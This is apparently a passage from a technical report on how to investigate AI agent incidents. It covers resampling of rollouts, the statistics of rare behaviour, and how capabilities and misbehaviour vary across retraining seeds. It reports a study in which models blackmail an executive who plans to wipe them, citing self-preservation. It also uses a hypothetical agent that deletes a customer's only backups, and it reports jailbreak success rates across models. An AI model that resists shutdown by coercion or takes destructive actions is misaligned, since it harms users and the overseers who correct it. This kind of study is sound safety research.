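Grading errors can inflate figures like these. If each request were sampled 10,000 times, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm for 63 percent of requests. An investigator should read the flagged responses, or count something software can check exactly, such as a particular delete command. Even so, one clean rerun after an incident is very weak evidence that the model would not normally misbehave.

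### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 rollouts of coding agents. They put three models into two kinds of scaffolding and ran each combination on 500 real software problems, ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the temperature the model's developer suggests. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce this spread.

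Results on individual tasks vary more than the totals do. One agent solved 34.4 percent of the problems on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 percent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 percent all five times. Two temperature-zero runs in *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) solved 88 and 91 of the same 100 tasks, but the second run solved nine tasks that the first had failed and failed six that the first had solved. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks switched between pass and fail when the same model ran twice at temperature zero. An incident is more like a single task than a benchmark total, so an investigator should expect variation on this scale.

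Bjarnason and colleagues compared a failed run with a successful one and traced the difference to the point where the two diverged. Both were runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, given the same request to change a class in Django, a web framework. Their reasoning matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and later broke the program by inserting its code in the wrong place. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the problem.

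Newer models still perform inconsistently when they repeat a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task of two benchmarks. They scored consistency on a task as $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of successful runs. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can attempt a task in more ways.

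They also found that agents tend to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covers 1,140 rollouts by six models on 19 tool-calling tasks, reports instead that agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied the arguments, the details passed to each tool. Differences between the tasks may explain the disagreement. Varying the arguments had no measurable effect on success in those 19 tasks, but it would matter in the invented backup incident, where deleting a folder of temporary files and deleting the customer's only backups are the same tool call with different arguments.

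### Resampling from a chosen step

To resample an incident, the investigator restores the situation just before a chosen step, counts the harmful continuations, and counts again after changing one element. Rerunning the whole task gives a result that is hard to interpret, according to *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of how agents manage their context, because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change. Its method keeps everything before the decision fixed, edits only what the model sees at that point, and compares samples from the two versions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web agent had chosen at its first step. The next action in the edited run matched the original in only 28 percent of cases, and the two runs were already on substantially different pages. An investigator therefore cannot compare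 two runs line by line after an edit. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that instead resamples one step and measures how the distribution of final outcomes shifts.

The comparison also needs a baseline, because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt with no help. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated back office in which agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct inventories. Of 124 failures, only 78 recurred in at least one of two fresh attempts. For the 62 failures that proved most stable, 13 other models each read the failed rollout and proposed one replacement action. Canale and Soulis restored the state before that action, made the substitution and let the original agent continue five times. They also ran five continuations with the agent's original action as a placebo:

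$$\text{repair} = \text{success rate with the replacement} - \text{success rate with the original action}$$

As a placebo, Canale and Soulis restarted the failed rollouts at random steps without changing anything, and 27.7 percent of the continuations succeeded. Without this placebo, the diagnosing models would have received credit for those recoveries.

In one failure, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven of the models proposed a better email at step 43, and all five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five for a placebo that changed nothing. Another model changed a refund at step 42, and none of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo at that step. With only five runs each, a difference like the one between the two placebos can easily be chance, so an investigator studying a single incident needs far more runs.

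Canale and Soulis caution that a repair can work without revealing the original cause. In the backup incident, replacing the delete command with a question to the employee would save the backups no matter why the agent had deleted them. To find out what prompted the deletion, the investigator has to change something the agent saw, such as the timeout, and let the agent choose its own action.

### Which reasoning led to blackmail

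Investigators may be tempted to explain an incident by the agent's written reasoning, since it often includes a motive. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such stated motives affect what a model does. They used a scenario designed by Anthropic researchers, in which an AI assistant called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that the chief technology officer, Kyle, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival."

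Macar and colleagues took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight models. At every sentence, they cut off the text and let the model continue 100 times at a temperature of 0.7. Another model sorted the final responses into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. To measure a sentence's importance, they compared the outcomes when the model wrote something different at that point with the outcomes when the sentence stayed:

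$$\text{importance} = \sum_a P_{\text{without}}(a)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{without}}(a)}{P_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Here $a$ runs over the six categories. The value is zero if the sentence makes no difference and grows as the two distributions diverge.

This simple version made every type of sentence look about equally important, because when an idea is removed at one point, the model often writes it again a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore searched each continuation for a sentence with a similar meaning, resampled from there, and repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared. They called the number of rounds the sentence's resilience. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never reappeared.

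Sentences about self-preservation had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only 0.001 to 0.003. If there were only two outcomes, a change in the blackmail rate from 60 to 64 percent would give a value of about 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan, such as a decision to email Kyle and threaten exposure, mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation sentences look more like rationalizations than causes.

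This result covers only the sentences the model wrote, and a model might still pursue its survival without writing about it. Macar and colleagues call it a null finding and say it does not settle whether current models act to preserve themselves. A more direct test of whether the planned wipe prompted the blackmail would be to remove the wipe from the emails and count again how often the model resorts to blackmail.

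### Why inserted sentences misled

Earlier researchers had tested reasoning by inserting their own sentences into the model's text. Macar and colleagues compared this with resampling in the blackmail scenario and in one about whistleblowing, to see whether sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or an alternative plan would deter the model. The inserted sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model's reasoning in another run. To resample, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

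The inserted sentences had almost no effect, while the resampled ones had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail completely. The resampled sentences fit the surrounding text better. When a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" appeared in the middle of a passage about Kyle's keycard, the model went on discussing the keycard. Insertion itself cannot explain the difference, because a model continues from the text alone and would continue identically if someone had pasted in the same sentence it might have written. An investigator could conclude from the handwritten sentences that doubt makes no difference, when a doubt that followed from the model's own reasoning would have stopped the blackmail.

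In the backup incident, a handwritten line such as "I should check that these aren't the only backups" might fail for the same reason. Editing a tool result is safer because tool results come from outside the model, but the edited result should still look like something the backup service would return.

Resampling can also expose an influence that the model never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favored a particular wrong answer. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let the model finish 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had biased many small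 steps, so an investigator looking for the one false sentence in such a transcript might not find it.

In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a job candidate. The résumé stayed the same while the name changed to suggest a different gender and ethnicity. Macar and colleagues generated 500 reasoning texts for each version and grouped similar sentences. Sentences calling the candidate overqualified were among those that pushed the model toward rejection. The mix of sentences differed between versions, which no single transcript could have revealed. On average, these differences accounted for 77.5 percent of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and White men, although the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

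### The arithmetic of rare behavior

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that the uncertainty in an agent's success rate leveled off after about five attempts per task. Five attempts are of little use for behavior that occurs once in a thousand. As with random checks of a log, $n$ independent runs catch behavior with a true rate of $p$ at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it, the investigator needs

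$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Suppose the server agent deletes the backups in 1 of every 1,000 continuations from the restored context. The formula then gives 2,995 runs. With only 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no deletions would still be 37 percent.

Seeing the behavior once does not pin down its rate. If the investigator counts $x$ deletions in $n$ runs, with $\hat p = x/n$, the Wilson interval, which Larsen also uses, gives a range of plausible rates:

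$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 95 percent confidence, $z = 1.96$.

| Deletions counted | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 runs | 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 180 |
| 3 in 3,000 runs | 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 340 |
| 30 in 30,000 runs | 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 700 |
| 400 in 1,000 runs | 37% to 43% |

Finding out what prompted a rare behavior takes many more runs because the investigator has to compare two rates. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each version of the situation needs about

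$$n \approx 7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If removing the timeout halved the deletion rate from 40 to 20 percent, the investigator would need about 80 runs of each version to detect the difference. If it halved the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the investigator would need about 47,000 of each. The agent deleted the folder soon after the timeout, so the investigator can keep these runs short by stopping each one after the next few commands.

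Angell and colleagues reduce the number of runs with importance sampling. They add a fixed vector to the model's intermediate values, which makes harmful responses more common, and sample from this altered model. They then correct for the alteration by weighting each response $x_i$ by its probability under the original model, $p$, divided by its probability under the model used for sampling, $q$:

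$$\hat p_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the altered model is 300 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful response, that response counts as 1/300. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues applied it to single responses. It would be harder to use on long rollouts because the weighting ratio is a product over all the tokens, so a few samples could dominate the estimate.

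These rates all apply to a single context, so to predict how many customers will lose backups, the developer also needs to know how often agents reach similar situations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a small set of test prompts to forecast how the risk grows with the number of queries, but the forecasts depend on later queries resembling the test prompts, and an incident often begins with a situation that nobody thought to test.

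### When the count can be trusted

The investigator must be able to restore the environment. Canale and Soulis could do this because their back office was a simulation whose tools always gave the same output for the same input. Before changing anything, they re-executed every recorded action and checked that each result matched the original byte for byte. The company in the backup incident could rebuild only the folders that appear in the transcript.

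A mistake in this reconstruction can shift the outcomes systematically, and *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) explains that averaging more samples cannot generally remove such a shift. For example, if the real backup service would have answered a second query but the simulated one always times out, the measured deletion rate may be too high however many runs the investigator makes. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so the investigator should restore the original text exactly, including the date and the system prompt.

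The model may also infer that a reconstruction is a test, for example because the customer's files have placeholder names or the disk is suspiciously empty, and act more carefully than it did in the incident. Starting from the recorded context reduces this risk because that context is authentic. The investigator can also search the new reasoning for remarks about a test, although a model may recognize a test without writing that down. Resampling also requires access to the model, which investigators of real incidents have not always had.

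Investigators can't tell from even a perfect count what in training caused the behavior. One model might delete the backups in 40 percent of runs because reinforcement learning rewarded it for reporting success, and another might do it just as often because its fine-tuning data contained many careless cleanup scripts. Resampling would give the same count for both, so investigators would need retraining to tell the two causes apart.

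## Retraining experiments on how capabilities vary

Researchers measure how much retraining results vary by training a model several times with the same recipe but different seeds, then comparing the outcomes. Most track the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts, or the share of test questions it answers correctly. These averages usually differ little between runs. Answers to individual questions differ far more, and some skills appear in one run but not in another.

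### How one changed bit spreads

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make training produce a different model. They trained a small image-recognition network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, with every source of randomness fixed. Then they repeated the run after changing a single weight by the smallest amount the number format allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three, but only about a tenth of a point after all 500 passes. When they repeated the experiment with other weights, the finished networks' accuracy varied roughly as much as it did when all the initial weights came from a new seed.

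The training rule introduced earlier shows how such a difference can grow. Suppose two runs see the same batch, but their weights differ by a tiny amount $\delta_t$. In a direction where the loss has curvature $h$, one training step of size $\eta$ changes the difference to about

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (1-\eta h)\,\delta_t$$

The runs move closer together where the loss curves gently upward, as at the bottom of a valley, because the factor is below 1. They move apart where the loss curves downward, as on a ridge between two valleys, because $h$ is negative and the factor is above 1. They also move apart in very steep valleys, because each step overshoots the bottom. A factor of only 1.01 would multiply a difference by more than 400 million in 2,000 steps, enough to turn $5 \times 10^{-10}$ into 0.2. Linear models have no such ridges, and Summers and Dinneen found that a one-bit change to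 a linear model had almost no effect at any point in training.

This instability also explains why varying several sources of randomness together adds little to the variation between runs. When Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, with 100 runs each, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.23 percentage points for initial weights, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for random alterations of the images and 0.22 for the low-level library. Four independent contributions would combine to about 0.47, but the standard deviation with all four varying was 0.26. Any one source is enough to make runs diverge, and the training process then determines how far they spread.

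Researchers disagree about whether the start of training is especially sensitive. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations reliably make identical runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, but that this effect fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen kept training identical for the first 50 of 500 passes through the data before introducing any randomness, and final accuracy still varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start. These results may be compatible. Data shuffling disturbs every step after it begins, while a single small perturbation does not. Kwok and colleagues also compared the networks' weights and internal values, which can differ greatly between equally accurate networks. An investigator who restarts from an early checkpoint should expect a different final model unless the rest of training is also identical.

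### Why the average barely moves

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. At the longest, 64 passes through the data, accuracy averaged 94.42 percent with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best run scored 1.4 points above the worst. To test whether the higher-scoring networks were better in general, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The best quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, which shows that they had mostly been lucky with particular images.

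Jordan's explanation is that a network's errors on different images are almost independent of one another. For example, 36.2 percent of the runs classified one test image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97 percent of runs would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. With independent errors, the standard deviation of accuracy on $n$ questions is

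$$\text{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get question $i$ wrong. The formula gives 0.145 points for Jordan's networks, and the measured value was 0.149.

Two training runs can get nearly the same score while answering many questions differently. Suppose that every run answers 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 1,000. Two runs will differ on about 500 questions, but the gains and losses nearly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total score is only 0.16 percentage points. Real networks behave similarly. In the experiments by Summers and Dinneen, two networks trained with different seeds disagreed on about 10.7 percent of the images, and two copies of a small language model disagreed on about 17 percent of their predictions. A retrained model with the same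 benchmark score as the original may therefore respond differently to the prompt that caused the harm.

Jordan found exceptions in which some runs really are better than others. One is unstable training, including the fine-tuning of BERT-large, an early language model. Another is a test that differs from the training data, which is common in incidents. A recent case of fine-tuning looks like unstable training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one recipe, changing only the seed, and tested each model with greedy decoding on the same 1,000 questions. The scores varied roughly twice as much as the usual error margin for a test of that size, 3.4 points. Independent errors cannot produce a spread wider than that margin, so the models must have differed in overall ability.

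### Fifty pretraining runs

The most detailed public evidence for language models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added 45 training runs to five existing ones from Pythia, a family of open models built for research. This gave ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run took 143,000 steps over a collection of about 300 billion tokens and saved 154 checkpoints. The training recipe stayed the same, but new seeds changed the initial weights and the composition of the batches.

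Nearly all the runs developed in the same way. At every size, the models began to give better than random answers at around step 1,000, and accuracy then followed a similar course whatever the seed. Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of questions on which two models choose the same answer, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was about 0.5 at the end of training. If each question has four options that are chosen equally often, $p_e$ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means the models choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Jordan found the same pattern in image recognition. However, models this small are unsure about many questions, and stronger ones may agree more often.

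Two runs, both with 410 million weights, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, their test scores suddenly dropped, and they finished more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Van der Wal and colleagues computed statistics about the weights at every checkpoint, such as their overall size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the states in order. The outliers entered the third state too early, never made the usual move to the fourth, and later fell back to an earlier state as their performance collapsed. Their weights began to deviate long before their scores did. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably.

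This kind of diagnosis requires many intermediate checkpoints. The company in the backup incident kept only two and could not tell whether its training run had gone through such an episode. It is also risky to rely on a single repetition as evidence, since two of the ten runs at the largest size failed in this way. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used several of the same runs to estimate which kinds of text contributed most at each stage of training. The pattern was similar across ordinary seeds but qualitatively different in one of the outliers. An investigator whose repetition turned out to be an outlier could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about which data mattered.

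### Initial weights or data order

If one source of randomness mattered much more than the other, a developer could focus on recording that one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in a model with 300 million weights, using five runs per condition. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also separated them, in a model with 124 million weights.

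| Measure | Only initial weights vary | Only data order varies | Both vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of final loss (Kim and colleagues) | 0.0076 | 0.0072 | 0.0082 |
| Average difference between loss curves (Liu and colleagues) | 0.0111 | 0.0162 | not reported |

These differences are all small. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so a difference of 0.0076 typically changes that probability by less than 1 percent.

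The two rows are not interchangeable. Kim and colleagues compared finished models on a fixed set of text that none of them had trained on. Liu and colleagues compared every pair of runs throughout training:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{P\,S}\sum_{\text{pairs }(a,b)}\ \sum_{\text{steps }t}\bigl|\ell_a(t)-\ell_b(t)\bigr|$$

Here $\ell_a(t)$ is the smoothed training loss of run $a$ at step $t$, $P$ is the number of pairs and $S$ is the number of steps included, so $\Delta$ is the average gap over all pairs and steps. Even at a single step, the average gap between two runs is larger than the standard deviation, by a factor of about 1.13 if the losses follow a bell curve. Gaps in the middle of training may also be wider or narrower than at the end. When the data order varies, two runs train on different text at the same step, so their losses would differ somewhat even if their weights were identical.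 Smoothing only partly removes this effect. It doesn't arise when runs differ only in their initial weights, because they train on the same text at each step.

The two measures rank the sources in opposite orders, and neither ranking is reliable. With only five runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.0076 is compatible with a true value from about 0.005 to 0.022, so the difference between 0.0076 and 0.0072 isn't meaningful. The larger effect of data order in the second row may be partly due to the different text.

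Other evidence suggests that data order matters slightly more than initial weights. Kim and colleagues found that combining several models' predictions helped more when the models differed in data order than when they differed in initial weights, which suggests that their errors overlapped less. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* also found somewhat more deviation when only the data order changed. Jordan reviews earlier studies of image recognition that reached conflicting results, perhaps because which factor matters more depends on the training recipe. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) changed the overall size of the initial weights, not the seed. Final accuracy varied by 26.5 points with plain gradient descent and small steps, but by only 4.3 points with Adam, which belongs to the family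 of optimizers that Kim and Liu used.

A developer doesn't need to rank the two seeds and should record both. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, fixing either seed alone left most of the variation.

### Benchmark scores at 1 to 3 billion weights

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied a lot between runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² was 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect match). On one science benchmark, accuracy varied by up to 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints. A developer who keeps a series of late checkpoints can therefore learn which scores are unreliable without training a second model.

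Results at slightly larger sizes vary enough that the variation could easily be mistaken for a real effect. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that random initialization or data shuffling can change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. At 3 billion weights, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found that a short warm-up on artificial bracket sequences raised the average benchmark score by about 1.3 points, which is less than the variation Allen-Zhu reports. At this size, they ran two setups with three seeds each and every other setup once. Their score averages ten benchmarks, though, and averaging ten independent scores reduces random variation by a factor of about three.

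The number of retraining runs that a comparison needs depends on this variation. If runs of the same recipe have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the method used earlier to compare two rates implies that detecting a difference of $d$ between two recipes takes about

$$k \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs of each. Suppose the seed alone gives a standard deviation of 1 point. If the suspected data lowered the score by 1 point, the investigator would need about 16 runs with that data and 16 without it. An effect of 3 points would take only two or three of each. *ReScraper* (2026) compared two ways of cleaning web text by training a model with 400 million weights five times on each version. The averages were 0.154 and 0.142, the standard deviation was about 0.004 in both groups, and the worst run in the better group beat the best run in the other. Five runs were ample for a difference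 that large.

### Skills that only some seeds produce

An average and a standard deviation can mislead when runs fall into two groups. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, some seeds produced models that handled the longer numbers well and others produced models that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. Anyone who trained only one model at each size could have seen a sudden jump in ability, or no jump, depending on the seeds.

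The same thing happened with a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights, replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued its training on a mixture of news and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this with 80 seeds for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the data, most models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 percent, one group still scored near zero and another scored at least 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 percent, all 80 models learned the format. A version with 1.5 billion weights learned it reliably from the 10 percent mixture.

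If half the models score 0 and half score 30, the mean is 15, though no model scores near that. Zhao and colleagues also found two groups when they measured the loss, so the split is not just a product of marking answers right or wrong. However, they randomized only the last layers of the 0.5-billion-weight model, and full retraining might divide the runs differently.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the Pythia runs to study what happens inside a model when a skill appears. In one task, the model sees the numbers 1 to 9, then 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million. The skill appeared abruptly, at a different training step for each seed and earlier on average in larger models.

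The skill appeared at the same time as changes in the attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use. One head had learned to look at the previous token, and another had learned to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the first checkpoint that had the skill and imposed them on the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint had lacked little besides those patterns.

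With frequent checkpoints, an investigator could use the same method to find when a skill appeared and which heads it depends on. The timing alone would not identify the cause. A skill can appear thousands of steps earlier or later under another seed, so the training text just before the change may be unrelated to it.

Two groups of outcomes also make it harder to find a cause in the training data. Suppose the server agent in the backup incident did not recognize that a timeout leaves a question unanswered, and the developer suspects that a new dataset prevented it from learning this. If half of all seeds fail to produce the skill even without the new dataset, one failed run with it is little evidence that the dataset was the cause. Distinguishing a 50 percent success rate from a 90 percent one would take about 17 training runs with the dataset and 17 without it. Misaligned conduct can also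 vary between seeds.

### Hardware differences and silent errors

Fixing every seed does not remove the variation, because rounding differences between chips are more than large enough to make training runs diverge. When Summers and Dinneen fixed all the seeds and let only the low-level library vary, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5 percent of the images, almost the same as with new initial weights. Developers can eliminate these rounding differences with deterministic software, which is somewhat slower, but it cannot prevent a faulty chip from computing a wrong number.

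Silent data corruption occurs when a chip computes a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) compared models trained on real machines known to have this fault with a model trained on a healthy machine. The losses were almost the same, but the weights of the faulty machines' models drifted steadily away from those of the healthy machine's model. On one faulty machine, nothing differed for the first 450 steps, then the weights began to diverge quickly. The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, even though some made more frequent or more serious errors. The paper attributes this mainly to the shape of the loss surface, which fits the instability that Summers and Dinneen described. After fine-tuning, the faulty machines' models disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more than models trained with a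 different data order would.

Corruption can also be more harmful. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, a controlled study of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) observed brief spikes in the loss, lasting changes to the weights, and invalid values that spread through the calculation. They reduced the damage with a method that detects suspicious updates and repeats the latest training step.

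A spike in an old training log could therefore point to a hardware fault or to ordinary instability. If the developer kept the data order and a checkpoint from shortly before the spike, an investigator could repeat those steps on healthy machines. If the spike recurs, a faulty chip probably didn't cause it. If it disappears, the original hardware may have been at fault, but rounding differences might also have prevented the spike unless the replay was otherwise exact. Silent corruption can also keep an honest developer's exact replay from matching the original run, since a healthy machine will not repeat the error.

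### Why nobody repeats the largest runs

Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens each, the largest set of repeated pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues mention. The models' intermediate checkpoints are not public. Yamaguchi and colleagues also trained models of that size, but only once per configuration and, because of limited computing power, on a single data mixture.

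The main obstacle to repeating training runs is the amount of computation they require. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for every token, or about $9 \times 10^{21}$ operations for one of those 7-billion-weight models. A hypothetical frontier model using 100 billion weights per token and training on 20 trillion tokens would need $1.2 \times 10^{25}$, about 1,400 times as many. Repeating that run ten times would occupy an enormous number of chips and mostly produce models about as good as the first. Researchers who need to estimate the variation therefore measure it on small models, as *ReScraper* did, or use a substitute such as the late checkpoints in *Signal and Noise*.

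It is uncertain how well the small-scale results carry over to frontier models. Zhao and Baherwani each found that larger models acquired a given skill more reliably, so skills that depend on the seed in a small model may appear reliably in a frontier model. But a frontier model may be only just large enough for harder skills, and those could still depend on the seed. Stability also does not always improve with size, since both outliers in *PolyPythias* were among the largest models. The late checkpoints of a single run cannot show whether a skill depends on the seed, because they all share the same seed and may all have a skill that another seed would not have produced.

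## Retraining experiments on how misaligned behavior varies

Models retrained with the same recipe usually get similar average scores on capability tests. Their behavior is harder to compare, because refusing a harmful request or reporting a failure honestly often matters most in situations the training data did not cover. Early retraining experiments found that similarly trained models differ most in these situations.

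### Same test score, different behavior

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the data order and the initial weights of a small final layer. Accuracy on the standard test ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 percent. But on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent. Many of the models had learned the shortcut of answering yes whenever all the words of one sentence appear in the other. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that the models using the shortcut and the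 models using grammar had settled in separate valleys of the loss surface.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. They trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.11 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large, on heavily pixelated ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. Ten models for detecting eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data.

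D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with flaws that any accurate model would learn from the data. In one skin-cancer dataset, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, so a model could score best only by using the ink. Retraining would reproduce that flaw nearly every time. When models can score equally well with or without a flaw, it may appear in some runs and not in others.

The server agent in the invented backup incident could have had either kind of flaw. Suppose its fine-tuning data contained thousands of cleanup tasks in which the backup service answered, and none in which it timed out. The rules "delete unless the service objects" and "delete only if the service confirms" would fit those examples equally well. The seed could then determine which rule the model learned, and no test built from similar tasks would reveal which one it had learned.

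### Refusals after retraining

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on refusals. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. The experiment used 150 models with 1 billion weights each, made from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining seeds per dataset and two safety-training seeds per pretrained model. Each model answered about 3,200 jailbreaks 20 times each. For every pair of models, Chang and colleagues correlated the jailbreaks' success rates on one model with their success rates on the other, and corrected for sampling noise so that two identical models would score 1.

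| What the two models have in common | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with a different seed for safety training | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data and seed, but separate runs (one dataset only) | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining data nor the run | 0.779 |

The pretraining run therefore affected which prompts a model failed to refuse much more than the data did. Reusing the seed made these failures only slightly more consistent between runs, as the second row shows. Even two runs with the same seed, hardware and software correlated at only 0.851, because the GPUs' arithmetic was not fully deterministic. By contrast, the dataset accounted for about 49 percent of the variation in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32 percent and the safety-training seed for 19 percent, all with wide margins of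 error.

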